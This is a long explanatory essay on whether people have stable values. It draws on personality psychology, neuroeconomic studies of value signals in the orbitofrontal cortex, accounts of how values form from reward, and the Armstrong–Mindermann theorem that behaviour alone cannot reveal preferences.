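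They suggest several other explanations. People need a car before they can drive dangerously, smokers may be addicted, and lottery tasks partly measure skill with numbers. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, while reports of unethical behaviour had only 0.18. So a heavy smoker may give very stable answers from which we learn little about her general attitude to risk.

This is a more serious problem for risk preference than the reversals between bets. A preference that changed from day to day could still be a single preference. But if a woman calls herself adventurous, never gambles and pumps the balloon an average number of times, the three measures may not be measuring the same thing. She might have several narrower preferences, about money, health and adventure, each of which lasts for years. Psychologists have mostly measured Schwartz's values by self-report, so they can't rule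 out a similar gap between those values and how people behave when observed.

### Does averaging reveal a value or manufacture one?

Averaging people's choices can't produce stable differences between them if none exist. Suppose Ann and her neighbours always choose between tea and coffee by tossing a fair coin. If we compare each person's average over her first 500 choices with her average over the next 500, some people will have chosen tea slightly more often than others in each half, but they will be the same people only by luck. In the formula above, if r is zero, the result is zero however many acts we include. When the averages do agree, something is influencing each person's choices in the same direction in both halves.

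A stable average needn't reflect something a person cares about. If Ann's office supplies only tea, her average will be very stable until she changes jobs. Habits, addictions and poverty can also produce stable averages. Ann's sister would still have to put the tea on the high shelf to find out whether Ann values it.

Averages can also combine behaviours that are only weakly related. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake published a study of conscientiousness among college students that measured 19 kinds of behaviour, such as attending lectures and handing in work on time. Students were fairly consistent over time in each behaviour. But even after averaging over occasions, the correlation between one behaviour and another was only about 0.13, so a student who never missed a lecture might well have an untidy room.

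For a correlation of 0.13, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.74 between the average of 19 such behaviours and the average of 19 others. Epstein and Mischel could both cite this result as support. The students do differ in some general tendency, which becomes visible only in the average. But that tendency has little influence on any particular behaviour, and someone who saw only the 0.74 would expect it to explain much more than it does.

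Researchers can create a pattern by choosing what to average. Skimina and colleagues compared the values of 703 Polish participants with how often they had performed 209 everyday acts in the past year. Most correlations were weak. When the researchers combined the ten acts most strongly related to each value, the average correlation rose to 0.32. But they used the same data to pick the acts and to calculate the correlation. If values had no connection with behaviour, and the acts were unrelated to each other, choosing the best ten of 209 in a sample of that size would still produce a correlation of about 0.28. The acts were related, so chance would produce a lower correlation than that, but it could still explain much of the improvement.

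Some of the correlations are too strong to be explained by chance. By chance alone, the largest of 209 correlations would be only about 0.11. Valuing tradition correlated with praying (0.34) and with saying a blessing at meals (0.36), and valuing freedom of thought correlated with buying books (0.32). These results aren't surprising, but they connect what people say they care about with several things they report doing.

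The case for stable values is strongest for a person's broad priorities, which last for years and have some bearing on what she later does. Her values are much less stable in a single situation, because each one competes with hurry, habit and her other values. When she chooses between nearly equal options, she often has no stable preference, and we can't infer what she wanted in any one such choice from an average over many. Ann may care about her health for 30 years without ever having a settled view on whether one more cup of tea is worth slightly worse sleep.

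## Does the brain contain anything that corresponds to a value?

If a person's broad priorities last for years, something in her brain presumably keeps them going. Most neuroscientists have instead looked for a signal for how much a person or animal wants an option at the moment of choosing.

Ann sometimes has to choose between things with little in common, such as a cup of tea and ten more minutes in bed. According to the common-currency hypothesis, her brain gives each option a number on a single scale, and she takes whichever gets the higher number.

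The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The average winnings are

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …,

which is infinite, but people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli suggested that they go by how much the money is worth to them, and that this grows only as the logarithm of the amount. The game is then worth the same as a certain $2, leaving aside what the player already owns.

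Economists have long used subjective values, usually without claiming that anyone's brain calculates them. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain during choices, have looked for signs that it does calculate these values.

### Monkeys and juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices. They varied the juices and the amounts offered. A monkey's choices showed how many drops of one juice it would accept in place of one drop of the other, which was 4.1 drops in one example.

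One group of cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, a second tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third tracked only which juice it chose. In the example, a cell in the second group should fire about as strongly for one drop of the better juice as for four drops of the other. The cells responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they weren't just preparing an eye movement.

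*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes experiments that added delay, effort and the risk of getting nothing. In one of them, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked that trade-off too.

Most evidence from people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined several years of these studies and concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex represent nearly every kind of reward on one scale, or "common currency". *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which questions this idea, cites an experiment in which part of this area tracked people's exchange rate between money and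 attractive faces.

But each point in an fMRI image covers a great many neurons, so food and money could activate different cells in the same place. *The valuation system* (2013), an analysis of 206 studies, also found regions where activity sometimes rose with value and sometimes fell. Those regions may respond to how exciting or important an option is, whether it is good or bad.

### The case against a common currency

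Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that no brain region, including the orbitofrontal cortex, calculates economic values by default. They define such a value strictly as a single number for an option, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate these numbers when it has to.

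Their first reason for doubt is that people can often choose without using values. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents and consider size only if the rents are similar. In laboratory studies, people tend to compare options one feature at a time rather than assess one option at a time. Such rules also predict what people will pay for Bernoulli's game better than his theory does, because a curve steep enough to explain that game gives wrong predictions elsewhere.

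A signal can also correlate with value without measuring it. A monkey pays more attention to a juice it likes, gets more excited and moves faster, and any of these could change how a neuron fires. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value. With only three or four juices, some cells that merely identified a juice would by chance fire most for the favourite.

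Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. They describe a learning program called an actor-critic. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings more than the estimate. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. It then always chooses the third action and gets three drops, the most available, but those strengths don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

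People sometimes behave as though they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught people about two options that sometimes won money and two that sometimes lost it. When later asked to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, people tended to choose the losing one. Palminteri and colleagues thought that people had learned values, but had measured each one against the average for its pair. Hayden and Niv say that learning values can't explain the choice, because an option that sometimes wins is clearly worth more, but Palminteri and colleagues' explanation makes that claim seem too strong.

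### What has happened since

Hayden and Niv proposed a test. If neurons measure value, they should respond the same way to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice as to one picture that promises 0.2 ml, even if the monkey has never seen the two pictures together.

Some experiments have found brain activity that comes close to corresponding to a value. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's page *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes monkeys choosing between bundles of two rewards. When a monkey liked two bundles equally, single neurons responded similarly to both, even though the amounts of juice differed. Neurons that only identified the juices would be unlikely to respond this way. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025), 14 people bid for consumer goods, singly and in bundles, and then lay in a scanner while choosing between the goods and money. They valued a bundle at less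 than the sum of its parts. Activity in the same prefrontal network tracked the value of both single items and bundles, but on a different scale for each, which fits a value signal without fixed units.

Rescaling also offers an answer to the objection about alternatives. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), the cells adjust their responses to the range of amounts on offer. If nothing corrected for this, a monkey's preferences should shift whenever the range changed. They don't, so a later stage in the circuit presumably makes the correction.

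Other researchers have stimulated the region electrically. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), stimulation changed monkeys' choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between two offers without altering the value of either. These results are better evidence than a correlation, although the current spreads to cells of every kind.

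Results from rodents conflict. Inactivating part of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted choices between juices in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), but inactivating a different part did not in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018). Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that rats use value signals in this region to learn from what happened, not to decide what to do next. Rodents may lack a close counterpart of the primate region. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that several other brain areas also carry value signals and that interfering with them affects decisions too.

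Neuroscientists haven't settled this question. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) builds a model of decision-making from the three groups of cells found in 2006 and treats their role in choice as established. Hayden himself co-authored *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* (Ferro, Cash-Padgett and colleagues, 2024), which found that neurons followed the value of whichever offer a monkey was looking at. But *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) studied monkeys that gave up water to find out sooner whether a gamble had paid off, and found separate codes for the water and the information. The primate brain does seem to combine the amount, kind and risk of juice on offer into a rough measure of attractiveness. It is much less clear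 whether people use one such measure for every choice.

In perhaps the most relevant experiments for Ann, researchers let a monkey eat its fill of one food and then offer it a choice between that food and another. A healthy monkey switches to the other food at once. An actor that had only learned which action to repeat would keep choosing the first food until it had learned otherwise. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys adjust much less after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, think the region predicts outcomes from what an animal knows about its situation, and point out that animals don't need it for simple choices between things they have already tried. Whether the region signals values or predicts outcomes, it helps an animal switch as Ann does when she hears of decaffeinated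 tea.

### Wanting without liking

Hayden and Niv mention in a footnote that measuring value by choices captures "wanting" but not "liking". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge drew this distinction after studying the facial expressions of rats, which, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes.

Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed no more sign of enjoying it than other mice. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting, while liking depends on other systems, including small areas that respond to the brain's own opioids. He and Robinson think that in addiction wanting can grow while liking stays the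 same or fades.

The brain may contain no single quantity that corresponds to a value. If Ann craves her morning tea but barely enjoys it, the cells whose activity predicts her choice will respond strongly to the tea, and the cells that register pleasure won't. A neuroscientist who could read both signals perfectly would still have to decide which, if either, to call her value. Neither signal has to match her considered wish to give up caffeine.

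### From a passing signal to honesty

Even if neuroscientists agreed about everything else, a brain signal for how attractive one cup of tea is at seven in the morning couldn't be a value such as honesty. The signal concerns a single option and soon ends, and the same cup may produce a different firing rate after ten or twenty choices from a new range of options. Honesty lasts for decades, applies to situations Ann has never faced, and hardly ever involves comparing amounts.

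*Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (2013) distinguishes "core values" from "economic value", the benefit a person expects from an option. The two can still be connected. In a 2009 imaging study, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel asked dieters to rate foods for taste and health and then to choose what to eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed both ratings in dieters who resisted unhealthy food, but only taste in those who gave in. We would expect this if concern for health helped shape the activity, rather than being the activity itself. Similarly, if Ann is honest, lying should look less attractive to her whenever it is an option, and whatever makes it look that way has to persist between those occasions.

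Gordon Worley has proposed that human values are valence, meaning how good or bad the brain rates something. Charlie Steiner replied that Worley had made a fairly good case that the brain uses valence as a single currency for rating most decisions and predictions. But he doesn't think this makes valence the same as human values. By "values" he means what people also call preferences, tastes and intentions, and he thinks these belong to a higher level of description than the process that generates decisions. He argues that even saying someone acts requires the idea that she could have done something else, which isn't part of a physical description.

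Steiner seems right about what "value" means. We could know that a shop prices everything in pounds and still have no idea what it sells. Berridge's work also makes it unclear whether a single currency would measure wanting or liking. Worley answered that the higher level matters but isn't enough, because we also need to know how neurons produce what we recognise as value. That is also a fair point, and Shah's worry about new situations supports it.

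### Three accounts of how values grow out of reward

Several writers on AI have tried to say what produces people's lasting values. They agree that people are born with a fairly simple reward system and a large cortex that learns, and that nobody is born valuing honesty. They disagree about what holds such a value in place once it has formed. (John Wentworth and David Lorell use reward differently, as evidence from which a person learns what she values.)

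Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gives innate drives the largest continuing role. He divides the brain into a part, mainly the cortex, that learns almost everything during life, and an older part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains drives set by the genes. A thought becomes attractive when it regularly leads to something these drives reward. If Ann's parents admired her for telling the truth, and people have an innate drive to be admired, then the thought of being honest would gradually become attractive in itself.

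On this account, a change in a drive should be able to change what someone wants before she has had any new experience of the thing she wants. Robinson and Berridge observed this in rats in 2013. Whenever a certain lever appeared, the rats got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed that water. Byrnes has discussed this experiment at length, and it supports his account of appetites well. His explanation of honesty is more speculative, because it relies on innate social drives whose circuits nobody has yet mapped in detail.

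Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, published in 2022, puts more weight on a person's history. When a toddler drinks juice and finds it rewarding, her brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. The result is a "shard", a group of learned tendencies that becomes active in situations like those where it formed. As she learns more about the world, the shard can influence plans based on that knowledge, such as a trip to the fridge. She ends up wanting juice rather than reward, which would explain why most people refuse a drug they expect to feel wonderful.

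Shard theory predicts that values depend heavily on circumstances. Someone who learned to help people she could see should do more for a crying child in front of her than for thousands far away, as most people do. The theory also fits the students who never missed a lecture but had untidy rooms, though a theory that explains everything by habit would fit them equally well. Turner and colleagues later found something similar in an artificial network trained to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and they could redirect it by changing the internal activity that tracked the cheese. So, at least in a small network, training with rewards can produce more than one goal. The salt-starved rats are harder to explain with shard theory, because they had never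 been rewarded for seeking salt.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks values are mainly concepts that people learn through language. Ann's idea of honesty would consist of its associations with other ideas, such as trust, courage and shame, which she picked up from the people around her. It affects her behaviour partly because some of those ideas have become linked to reward, and partly because she copies conduct that others approve of. Millidge thinks innate drives only loosely constrain such values. Once someone has food and shelter, her drives leave many of her goals undecided, and she adopts goals from her culture. He calls the details speculative and expects many of them to be wrong, but he has no doubt that human values exist.

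If Millidge is right, words alone should be able to change what people value, and sometimes they can. In 2014 Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv reported that a half-hour session of reading and writing about helping others raised the importance people gave to benevolence. The change lasted at least four weeks, and people became more willing to volunteer. But the participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped for. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) found that people's values differ far more within countries than between them, which is less favourable to Millidge. He could answer that two people in the same country may grow up hearing very different things.

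Studying people with brain injuries could be another way to test whether values depend on language. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still do arithmetic and work out what somebody else believes. If they also still keep promises and resent being cheated, people may need language to acquire values such as honesty but not to retain them.

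## Can a person's values be told apart from her mistakes?

Nobody can yet read a person's values from her brain, so we have to infer them mostly from what she does. But people also act out of habit, haste and confusion. To work out what she wants, we have to decide which of her actions were mistakes, and we seem to need to know what she wants before we can decide that.

Jane's canteen offers cake and fruit for dessert. Some days the cake comes first on the counter, and other days the fruit does. Jane always takes whichever comes first. A robot will now fetch her dessert, and it can already predict correctly what she would take on any day. At least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and the robot should act differently under each.

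| How Jane chooses | What she wants | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|
| She takes what she wants most | Whichever dessert comes first | The first dessert |
| She takes what she wants least | Whichever dessert comes second | The second dessert |
| She takes the first dessert out of habit | Anything at all, such as fruit every day | Whatever that is, such as fruit every day |

Which explanation is true also matters if the robot can rearrange the counter. If Jane wants whatever comes first, rearranging the desserts won't help, because she already gets what she wants. If she always takes what she wants least, it won't help either, because she will take the wrong dessert from any arrangement. If she wants fruit but takes the first dessert out of habit, the robot can put the fruit first every day and let her help herself.

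### Any behaviour fits any wants

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same problem arises for everyone. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skills, biases and confusions. If her policy is π, any pair of p and R for which p(R) = π is a possible explanation of her behaviour.

If Jane takes what she wants most, R is 1 for the first dessert and 0 for the second, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. If she takes what she wants least, R is −1 for the first dessert and 0 for the second, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged. The habit planner ignores R and always produces π, so R can take any values, including zero everywhere.

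They prove that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because the habit planner returns π for every R. Jane's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the observer already knows her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the result a no-free-lunch theorem, a name for results showing that no method of inference works without assumptions.

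The same point holds for probabilities. How strongly Jane's policy supports a reward function depends on

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p,

and an observer can't calculate this without first deciding how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is slightly misleading, because what Jane wants is itself a fact about Jane, and nobody has to decide what she ought to want.

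Someone who knows only Jane's behaviour can't show that she has values or that she has none. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports neither conclusion, since they assume throughout that a person has a reward function and ask whether an observer could find it. An eliminativist might describe Jane as a habit planner with a reward of zero everywhere, meaning that she has a routine and no wants, and this fits her behaviour as well as the other explanations.

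The robot may also make serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure these by regret, which is how much less reward the robot's policy earns than the best policy would. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function will make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. In Jane's case, rewards run from −1 to 1. If cake is worth −1 to her and fruit 1, a robot that brings cake has a regret of 2, the maximum. The opposite rewards fit her behaviour equally well, and under those a robot that brings fruit has a regret of 2. If the robot tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 either way, and no policy can guarantee less. This is a worst case, though, and a robot that made sensible guesses about Jane might usually do much better.

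### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour one theory over the other, so we reject the angels by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler theory. This choice matters little in physics, since both theories make the same predictions, but it matters a good deal for Jane, because the robot would bring her different desserts depending on which explanation of her behaviour it accepted.

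Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't pick out the right explanation of a person. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can recover Jane's policy from any explanation by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. And we can build each explanation in the table from her policy with a few extra lines of code. For the first, we only have to add that she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does. So all three are about as simple as an explanation of Jane can be. We can also reverse any explanation by adding a couple of minus signs, so we can't even tell from simplicity whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

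Jane's friends would probably give a longer explanation, perhaps that she wants fruit because she is trying to eat well, but has her mind on work at lunchtime and takes the first thing she sees. Nothing in her policy favours fruit over cake, so if we swapped the words "cake" and "fruit" throughout a record of her choices, she would still be following the same policy. Her wish for fruit therefore has to be added as extra information, and a rule that favours short explanations will leave it out.

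A similar explanation of a real person would need far more information. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment where students' social security numbers influenced what they would pay for products. A full account of someone's biases would have to say how much such numbers affect her, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also depend on who was judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even one person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

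Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step, that any reasonable explanation is more complex than the simplest ones, as a conjecture. A conference reviewer at first thought it unjustified but found their answer convincing. The same reviewer thought the result about simplicity was the important one and saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem, because Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved much the same thing in 2017 about agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no human data. The theorem doesn't need any, because it is about what could be inferred from any behaviour, not how people usually behave.

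The result has one technical weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The friends' explanation could be a single character in a language designed for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages. Nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely, but few people would want their argument to depend on an unreasonable language.

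Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the habit explanation still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table. But then we could say that Jane acts out of habit on some days and takes what she wants most on the others, and divide the days so that the planner and the reward function meet this requirement.

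Dennett's test, which counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data, doesn't settle the matter either. "Jane wants fruit but is distracted" doesn't shorten the record of Jane's desserts any more than "Jane takes the first dessert" does. If the first description captures a real pattern, it must shorten some other record, such as what she buys at the supermarket or tells her doctor.

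### If we knew that Jane was rational

Researchers had known since at least 2000 that inferring rewards was ambiguous even when the agent made no mistakes. One kind of ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all of Jane's rewards, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change how she ranks her options.

Another kind needs more care. Suppose that Jane is rational and walks to the counter to get fruit. Perhaps she cares only about the fruit. Or perhaps reaching the counter is also worth 5 to her, and leaving it costs her 5. Since she always leaves with her dessert, the two cancel out, and she behaves the same way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form. An observer can't distinguish a reward r from

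r(s, a) + β × Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s), summed over all next states s′.

Here h assigns each state a number of our choice, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and β is how much the agent values the next step compared with the present one. In the example, β is 1, and h is 5 at the counter and 0 elsewhere.

Watching Jane in different surroundings can resolve this. If we remove the desserts and let her stay at the counter as long as she wants, a rational Jane who likes being there will go to it, while one who cares only about fruit will have no reason to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

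Testing more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann added. If Jane goes to the empty counter, she may like it there, she may hate it and be choosing what she wants least, or she may go there every day at noon without thinking. Her behaviour in each new environment is part of her policy, and all three explanations can account for it.

In practice, researchers assume that people follow some rule for turning rewards into actions, such as choosing better options more often than worse ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity about a person's rewards remains under several popular rules, and how wrong each rule can be before the inferences fail. It concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate both problems, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

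### What else could an observer use?

Jane's robot might do better if it could see how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has a strong hand and has to decide whether to call or fold. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to her opponent and want him to win, hoping to flatter him. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call. She might call for the money because her cards will probably win, or call to let him win because his confident manner convinces her that he has the better hand.

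Both explanations predict that she will call, but they describe different procedures. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could see which procedure she used would know which goal she had.

So the theorem shows only that behaviour alone won't reveal a person's values, which leaves open whether other evidence could. But reading a brain is harder than reading a program with helpful labels. Even in such a program, Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. In Jane's brain, we would have to decide which activity counts as wanting fruit, and Berridge's separation of wanting from liking shows that this may not be obvious.

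People also interpret each other without looking inside anyone's head, and they often agree. Hardly anyone in the canteen would think Jane takes the first dessert because she hates it. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine will need some too. They hope a few would be enough for it to learn the rest from data.

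Part of this shared understanding may come from what "want" means. If Jane avoided what she "wanted" every time, most of us would say we had misused the word. This is a good reason to reject the minimiser, but it doesn't show whether Jane wants fruit, cake or whatever comes first. Shared assumptions make it much easier to rule out strange explanations than to choose between ordinary ones.

It is often more useful to know something about a particular bias. Suppose that Jane occasionally makes an exception. When fruit comes first, she takes it 98 times out of 100, and when cake comes first, she takes it 90 times out of 100. We assume that coming first adds the same amount d to the log odds of taking either dessert, and that preferring fruit adds u to the log odds of taking fruit. Then

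d + u = ln(98/2) ≈ 3.89 and d − u = ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20,

so d is about 3.04 and u about 0.85. If neither dessert came first, Jane would take fruit about 70% of the time. The robot can now infer that she prefers fruit, although what she takes depends mostly on the display.

The inference depends on treating the pull of the display as a bias rather than something Jane enjoys. It also assumes that she isn't seeking what she wants least. If she were, the same figures would mean that she prefers cake. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples of how much such assumptions matter. An AI system might infer that a man drinks coffee by mistake, because he would rather wake up without needing it. It might equally infer that he avoids heroin by mistake, because if he tried it, he would then behave as though he wanted it.

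*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same strategy to language models playing games with a partner. It estimates what a model prefers, θ, together with how its preferences lead to choices, ψ:

P(θ, ψ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(ψ) × the probability of each choice given θ and ψ.

The first two terms are the researchers' assumptions before they see any choices. Estimating the preferences and the mistakes together is more honest than pretending to know ψ, because uncertainty about the mistakes carries over into the estimate of the preferences. But if we applied this to the original Jane, who never makes an exception, and assumed that the display affects both desserts equally, her choices would not change our view about cake and fruit.

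We could also study people whose wants we already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes learning how rewards lead to behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. For example, we might pay some of Jane's colleagues to come back with fruit, see how often they return with cake when cake comes first, and correct for the same error in Jane. This would work only if her mistakes resemble theirs and if earning the money is really what they want.

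Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning which actions bring her the most reward. Her later choices are therefore better evidence of what she values than her early ones. The goal is to infer a reward function that is close to hers or leads to similar behaviour, not to recover hers exactly. Jane has presumably known where the fruit is for years, so her habit is unlikely to be a beginner's mistake.

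*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who only watches can't separate a bias that doesn't fade from a person's preferences. But if the bias depends on her beliefs, as when she favours evidence for what she already thinks, the observer can separate the two by giving her a series of choices that bring no reward. Jane's robot might try something similar by putting two empty plates on the counter. If she still takes the first one, an appetite for cake or fruit can't be the reason. But she might like taking whatever comes first, so the robot would again have to assume something about which kinds of bias are possible.

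### Economists in the cafeteria

Economists have been arguing about almost the same case since 2003. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler imagined a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever food is most prominent, and asked how its director should arrange the counter. They thought the director should make the customers better off by the customers' own judgement. They counted a decision as bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for the attempt to work out what people would prefer without such failings.

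In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these economists assume a planner, made up of a rational chooser and a list of faults, and look for the reward function that fits it. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a precise version of this method for doctors choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments to a theory that allows for distorted probabilities and an exaggerated fear of losses. She then chooses the treatment the patient would choose without those two distortions.

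Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by a person's choices and don't try to recover her true preferences. Their rule, roughly, is that x is better than y for her if she never chooses y when x is available. They use the term "ancillary conditions" for circumstances, such as the order of the desserts, that affect her choice but shouldn't matter to somebody choosing for her.

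By this rule, neither cake nor fruit is better for Jane, since she sometimes takes each when the other is available. Suppose the canteen also serves rice pudding, which she never takes when cake or fruit is available. Then cake and fruit are both better for her than rice pudding, and the robot should bring one of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule leaves some comparisons open, and say we should "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

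Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to discard some choices, such as those made while confused. If we discard the days when cake came first, fruit is better for Jane, and if we discard the days when fruit came first, cake is better. We would need a reason to discard one set rather than the other. They discuss a person who prefers one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people would trust her earlier choice because she was free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because only then could she properly appreciate the reward. Bernheim and Rangel say her pattern of choices can't settle that dispute.

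This approach avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it doesn't try to find a reward function. If Jane always took what she wanted least, the rule would recommend what she wanted least. Bernheim and Rangel would reply that choices deserve respect because they are choices, not because they reveal something else. That is a normative assumption, but they state it openly. Their theory is compatible with Jane having a hidden preference for fruit or no preference at all.

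### Is there a rational Jane inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a more fundamental objection to preference purification. They say it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell produces the mistakes, and economists try to work out what the inner agent wants. But no known psychological theory includes such an agent, and psychologists have to explain consistent choices just as much as inconsistent ones.

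Some mistakes are easy to identify. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely say that she would rather have paid less. The prices rank the options independently of her state of mind, but we have no such ranking for a choice between cake and fruit.

To show what might be missing, they imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit much as Jane does. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to all published information. They ask whether the position of the cake would affect what SuperReasoner chooses.

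SuperReasoner might reason correctly and still choose a dessert because it is more prominent. He notices both desserts, knows exactly what each would do to his health, and can resist any temptation he decides to resist. But he also has to weigh health against pleasure, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that intelligence and information always determine how to do this. If they don't, he may have no better reason to choose the less prominent dessert. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to the more prominent one, and in that case he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

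If a rational person must always have a settled preference, SuperReasoner would have to adopt one, perhaps arbitrarily. But if he picks fruit for no particular reason, we can hardly say that Joe preferred fruit all along.

Infante and colleagues also consider an argument from Michael Bacharach, who studied how people frame decisions. Joe may see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back". If so, he isn't inconsistent when he chooses differently on a day when the cake is at the back, because he sees that as a different option. He is then like Jane, who wants whichever dessert comes first. A theorist can call her irrational only after deciding that position doesn't matter.

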